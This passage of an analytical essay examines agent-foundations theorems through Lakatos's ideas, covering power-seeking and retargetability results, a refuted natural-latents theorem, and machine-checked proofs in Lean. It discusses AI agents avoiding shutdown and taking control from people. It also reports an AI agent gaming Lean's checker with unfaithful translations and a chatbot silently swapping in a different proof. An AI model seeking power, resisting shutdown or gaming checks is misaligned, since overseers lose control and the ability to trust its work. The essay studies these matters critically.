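The proof generalizes the count from the corridor example. In six settings, the agent goes left. Swapping the reward on the left with any one of the three on the right makes it go right instead. These swaps produce 3 × 6 = 18 different settings, so at least three times as many settings lead right as left. In general, if you can turn each setting that leads left into n allowed settings that lead right, without producing the same one twice, then at least n times as many settings lead right as left. The 2021 theorems guaranteed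 only that at least as many settings lead right as left.

This argument doesn't assume that the agent maximises anything. An agent that chooses a room at random also tends to go right, since it does so three-quarters of the time under every setting. A simple learner that tries each action and repeats the best one is retargetable too. But an agent that goes left regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

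Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning methods to be more retargetable, and they illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. An early learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could redirect it to the others. The first room contains a key, and a sword is further away. If a program can reach several more rooms but stays in the first, the reward for a key must be higher than the reward for a sword, and swapping the two rewards will send the program after the sword. People want AI systems that they can direct to many different tasks, so on this view retargetability makes a system both useful and likely to seek power.

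The example assumes that every item has a positive value. If all the items had negative values, the program would do best to pick up nothing, and no swap would make it leave. So the result depends on which settings are allowed as well as on how good the program is.

Settings of this kind also suggest an answer to the Dreamland objection. Here the reward depends only on a few features, the items the player has. If the agent's reward could depend only on what it is doing, thirty rooms for counting sheep would have the same features and count once. An agent could then value those rooms equally, and we could still count the different activities. But someone would have to choose which features matter, and a different choice would give a different count.

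The objection about designers still applies to retargetability, which involves counting settings without establishing which ones people will choose. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards in training would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they have proved, needs its own argument, and covers only systems that reinforcement learning describes well.

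Turner has become more doubtful about the link between rewards and goals. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli report his view that rewards alter a network during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, showing that a claim holds for most reward functions doesn't show that it holds for most of the goals that trained agents will have.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the theory by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They argued that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to what Thorstad asks for, but he counts their work among the results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which fall far short of disempowering humanity.

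### What would have to be true of trained agents

To get from the power-seeking theorems to a prediction of catastrophe, someone has to add a premise like this:

*Training will give many capable agents goals that taking control from people would serve, and those agents will care so little about anything else that they will take it if they can.*

Some evidence suggests that training can produce unintended goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He accepts that such mistakes happen, but says no known example comes close to the degree of error the premise requires, and that many examples involve very simple systems.

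His evidence on the other side is weaker. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving tumours to every living person to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise an objection to a terrible plan when someone describes the plan to it, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task in which nobody raised the question.

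Better evidence would come from training many agents with different rewards, then giving each one unfamiliar tasks that would be easier if it controlled something people wanted to keep. Researchers could record how many agents took control, and whether they stopped when taking control would hurt people more. If more capable agents took control more often, however much it hurt people, that would support the premise. Thorstad's view would gain support if more capable agents were more willing to give up an advantage for people's sake. Either result would depend on the goals that training had produced, which need not be spread evenly over the 24 orderings.

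## Whether the critics' objections are counterexamples in Lakatos's sense

Critics have objected to nearly every theorem so far, but few of them claim to have found a mistake in a proof. Lakatos's distinctions suggest an argument about what they have found instead:

1. Someone offers a formal result as the answer to an informal problem.
2. Critics describe a case that meets the formal condition but fails the informal demand.
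3. Such a case refutes the bridge claim and leaves the theorem intact.

If all three premises are true, the objections are heuristic falsifiers, and citing the proof does not answer them. The argument works well for Pareto optimality, which was offered as a sign of AIXI's intelligence. An agent that always presses left is also Pareto optimal, and nobody considers that agent intelligent. For most of the other results, at least one premise is open to doubt.

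### Claims to have solved part of a problem

The first premise often overstates what people claimed. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution and say their criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. A market that posts nonsense for its first 10^100 days meets the criterion, but this doesn't refute their claim, because the portion of good reasoning that the criterion leaves out may be what would rule out such a market.

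A claim as modest as "partial solution" could become impossible to refute. Even the foolish reasoner that believes every sentence until it finds a disproof has part of what makes a good reasoner, since it ends up right. So the claim is informative only if we know which part is solved. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata and say which 12 their solution satisfies, so a critic can examine them one at a time. One desideratum is that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it. Even they say it isn't completely clear that this is desirable, because people may have implicit knowledge and because it is hard to say where the series "she knows that she knows that she knows" should stop.

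The modest claim could still be wrong, because if resisting efficient traders is part of good reasoning, every good reasoner should do it. No polynomial-time program can, since a trader could compute its prices in advance. An excellent reasoner that also ran efficiently would therefore meet the informal demand but fail the formal condition, the reverse of the nonsense market. The natural repair is to require a good reasoner to resist only traders with sufficiently less computing power than it has. This is lemma-incorporation, because the construction works only if the reasoner can out-compute the traders.

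Bolder claims tend to appear in announcements, such as MIRI's promise of "a major breakthrough". Refuting an announcement doesn't refute the paper it describes, so critics should say which sentence they are attacking. "Breakthrough" is also a judgement of importance, which no single case could refute.

### Objections that describe no case

The objection that an algorithm is too slow is a counterexample only if the original problem included a limit on time. Hutter's problem had no such limit, because he wanted AIXI to be a standard of intelligence, and a standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it. Efficiency is among the 17 desiderata for logical induction, so slowness is a counterexample to the claim that logical induction solves the whole problem. But "Logical Induction" already lists slowness among its algorithm's drawbacks, so the objection is not new to readers of the paper.

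The objection that the theorems are "irrelevant to real systems" is a forecast about usefulness, like Daniel Dewey's 10 percent, and the evidence for it is a track record. It isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't describe a case, and it could be true even of a definition that matched the informal idea perfectly. To turn it into a counterexample, a critic would have to find a real system that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but doesn't behave as the informal claim predicts. For example, a critic of the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility could look for a very capable AI model that keeps stable gaps in its preferences and never loses anything because of them.

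Other critics show that a conclusion doesn't follow, without showing that it's false. For instance, Rohin Shah's example of a twitching robot leaves open whether capable agents will have recognisable goals. In Lakatos's terms, Shah found a hidden lemma, which people who believe the conclusion can try to defend separately.

### Whether people agree about the cases

A case refutes a bridge claim only if it clearly fails the informal demand. Lakatos's mathematicians had some clear cases. Currie observes that we readily accept the picture frame as a genuine polyhedron, but he is less sure about the cylinder and the joined tetrahedra. The frame therefore refutes Euler's formula in the ordinary sense of "polyhedron", while the cylinder refutes it only for someone willing to stretch the word.

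Agent foundations has a few cases as clear as the frame. An agent that wants only money should take $10 rather than $5, and a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 3 is reasoning badly. But many of the disputed cases are more like the cylinder. People disagree about whether a program should cooperate with its copy, and about how much harm an agent may risk in order to learn. When a critic relies on one of these, a defender can reply that the theorem was about a different problem.

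This reply may be monster-barring or an honest clarification. The two can be worded identically, so it helps to check when the distinction was first made. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged in their own paper that their theorems were about formulas rather than programs, so they did not invent the distinction later to save FairBot.

Restricting a conjecture reduces its content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so if the restriction came after the objection, we should ask whether the defender gave anything up. Someone who says that logical induction is only about the limit can answer the nonsense market objection, but can no longer offer the theorem as advice to a person with a deadline. If he still offers it, he is monster-barring. Leike and Hutter did give up a claim because of their results. They stopped treating AIXI as an absolute standard and called it a relative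 theory of intelligence.

A good restriction also has a reason besides the counterexample, and it applies to cases nobody has raised yet. Critch's conditions on FairBot's budget come from particular steps of his proof, and they cover every budget above the threshold. By contrast, "we only meant realistic agents" doesn't determine which agents are excluded until the defender explains what makes an agent realistic.

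So the third premise needs the condition that a case refutes a bridge claim for people who would judge that the case fails the informal demand even if they had never heard of the theorem. Nearly everyone judges that the nonsense market fails it, but only some decision theorists judge that mutual defection between copies does.

### The objections to each result

| Theorem | Informal claim | Objection | What it refutes | Response |
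|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor has a limited total error | We are justified in preferring simple hypotheses | The proof also works with other positive weights | The inference from the theorem, but not the preference itself | A narrower claim survives, that the predictor learns computable patterns |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Nothing is more intelligent than AIXI | Every other policy is Pareto optimal too | The bridge claim | Surrender by Leike and Hutter |
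| AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits that passes its proof test | It shows how to make AIXI practical | It greatly exceeds those limits itself | The claim about practice | Bounded inductive rationality needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses |
| Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in the mean | The agent learns to act well | An agent stuck in a trap can meet the standard | The bridge claim | None agreed |
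| A computable logical inductor exists | Its criterion captures good reasoning about unproved mathematics | Prices can be nonsense for 10^100 days | The claim that the criterion is sufficient | Garrabrant and colleagues had claimed only a portion |
| A logical inductor's prices become accurate | An agent can use them to choose well | An agent takes the $5 every time | The bridge claim about decisions | Bounded inductive rationality includes choices in its criterion |
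| Two unlimited FairBots cooperate | Programs that people can run will do the same | FairBot defects against itself if its budget is ten symbols | The claim for small budgets | Lemma-incorporation by Critch |
| Strategies with a reflective oracle include best responses to one another | This solves the grain of truth problem | The 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution | The claim to have a proof | Wyeth and colleagues supplied one for players who know the game |
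| Preferences that obey four axioms fit a utility function | Capable agents will pursue recognisable goals | A robot that only twitches fits one too | The inference from the theorem | An extra premise about what agents care about |
| Keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions | Trained agents will tend to seek power | Designers don't choose reward functions at random | The inference from a count to a likelihood | Retargetability covers imperfect agents, but the premise about training remains unproved |

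Only the objection about the grain of truth concerns a proof, and it identified a gap, not a false theorem.

### A theorem that was false

Critics did refute a theorem in 2025, in work on *natural latents*. A latent is a hidden variable used to explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different latents can translate one agent's latents into the other's.

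One of the conditions they work with is redundancy. Suppose two newspapers report on the same match, and let Λ be the score. Λ is redundant if either paper alone tells you almost as much about it as both papers together. Now forget the actual score, read only the second paper, and draw a new score Λ′ at random from the probabilities that this paper supports. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), they claimed to prove that Λ′ is almost as redundant as Λ. They measured errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

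D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is the average extra cost of describing outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. According to the theorem, the error for Λ′ is at most nine times the larger of the two errors for Λ.

The proof begins by shrinking all the errors in proportion, which it does by usually replacing Λ with a constant that carries no information. It is then enough to consider very small errors. For these, the proof approximates D(P‖Q) by a squared distance,

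2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

Three short steps lead from one distribution to the other, so the whole distance is at most three times the longest step, and its square is at most nine times the square of that step.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the proof. The approximation is good only if P(x)/Q(x) is close to 1, and shrinking the errors doesn't bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a rare outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q. For small z, the divergence is about 3.6z and the approximation gives about 1.6z. Both shrink as z does, but the divergence stays about 2.2 times as large as the approximation.

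Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error for Λ′ was more than ten times as large as the errors for Λ. They had therefore found both a broken step and what Lakatos calls a global counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell then worked out a series of examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing the nine in the theorem with a larger number wouldn't save it.

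Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found similar cases in their own numerical tests and put them down to rounding errors. Gillen was so sure of the proof that he spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. But after more precise calculations confirmed the counterexample, nobody disputed what it refuted. Wentworth and Lorell soon gave a probability of more than 80 percent that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. In most of the field's disputes, the two sides must first agree on what counts as good reasoning, but Wentworth and Lorell could accept this counterexample without settling that with their critics.

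In October 2025 the theorem came back in a different form. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used another measure,

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q. This measure is less sensitive to outcomes that Q makes extremely improbable. If P gives an outcome the small probability z, that outcome adds at most about 0.35z to JS, whereas its contribution to D(P‖Q) grows without limit as Q's probability for it approaches zero. The square root of JS also behaves like a distance, so an argument by short steps works. The new theorem covers a second condition as well, that the two papers tell you nothing more about each other once you know Λ. It limits the errors for Λ′ to five times the sum of the original errors.

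Changing the measure wasn't monster-barring, because Lorell begins by saying that he and Wentworth were wrong, and he names the new measure in his title. But it does raise a question about the bridge claim that a small Jensen-Shannon divergence is what we mean by "almost the same information". The new proof can be correct even if that claim is false. The old measure had a clear meaning as the loss from using the wrong model, and one commenter warned against treating such definitions as interchangeable tools. Lorell says that the new measure looks somewhat ad hoc and that he wants a better justification for whichever one they use.

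In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reports that he and Gillen were still trying to prove another part of the original project, namely that for every natural latent that involves some randomness, there is an almost equally good one that involves none.

The same project has also met a more usual kind of objection. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes agents whose models are very close by the old measure but whose latents don't match. This counts against the hope that similar minds will share concepts, even if every proof is correct. A reader asked whether this would ever happen to two agents trained on somewhat different data. That is a reasonable request for clarification, but it would become monster-barring if he counted data as realistic only when the latents matched.

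### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof checker such as Lean would not have accepted the faulty approximation, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and axioms. Passing this check shows that the derivation is correct, but not that the formal statement matches what people meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) Here are three attempts to state it for a set K:

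- If K is compact and not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is compact, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The first is the theorem, the second is false when K is empty, and the third is trivially true because you can choose x to be y. The third's conclusion holds even for 1/x on the numbers from 0 to 1, excluding 0, although the function has no maximum there. A proof of the third would therefore pass every check but establish nothing about maxima.

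AI systems now do much of this translation. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they change the meaning, using eight systems and 227 university-level statements to be translated into Lean. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models from different companies both rated it as matching the original. The gap between acceptance and faithfulness was widest for an agent that could use tools, including Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of its translations, but only 57.7 percent of the total counted as faithful, so 67 translations, about a third of those Lean accepted, did not.

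Most of the agent's improvement in getting translations accepted came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that improvement did not hold up when the translations were checked for meaning. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the agent revised its translations until Lean accepted them. Newer systems do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, approved 83 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own when it had a single attempt. These figures depend on language models' judgement, but a further review, which Zhang and colleagues validated with human labels, found real errors in most of the rejected translations by six of the seven single-attempt systems.

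Some researchers now warn their AI systems about this. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its system not to weaken a claim or choose definitions that make it trivially true. It also tells the system that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where "sorry" is the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a verified proof of it doesn't show that the original written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified a different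 proof from the one they had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Lean code for OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI claims that a solution can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and reaches its conclusion through a different infinite sum. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

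They also argue that faithful translation in general is harder than deciding which programs halt, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in arbitrarily complicated ways. This argument is about a method that would have to work for every text, so it doesn't rule out a mathematician checking one important statement by hand.

Formalising agent foundations in Lean would take two translations. The first turns an idea such as good reasoning into a mathematical definition, and the second turns that definition into Lean. Checking the Lean code against the paper would cover only the second. If someone formalised the main theorem of logical induction, a careful reader could confirm that "trader" means the same in Lean as in the 2016 paper. She would still have to decide whether resisting exploitation by such traders is a good account of reasoning, and she couldn't look up the answer in the paper.

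The first translation can go wrong even in number theory. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal statement of problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that they first needed someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

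The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle solved a version in which 1 counts as a power of each base, so the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so every whole number is a sum of some of them, by Brown's criterion. Without the 1s, the list begins with 3 and the criterion no longer applies.

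Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, as saying he believed the formal statement was faithful to the one on Thomas Bloom's website. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem much easier. Both can be right because, as Quanta Magazine reports, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. The publication record helps to distinguish clarification from monster-barring here, because the harder version appears in a paper that Erdős published with three colleagues in 1996, so nobody invented it to deny Aristotle a success.
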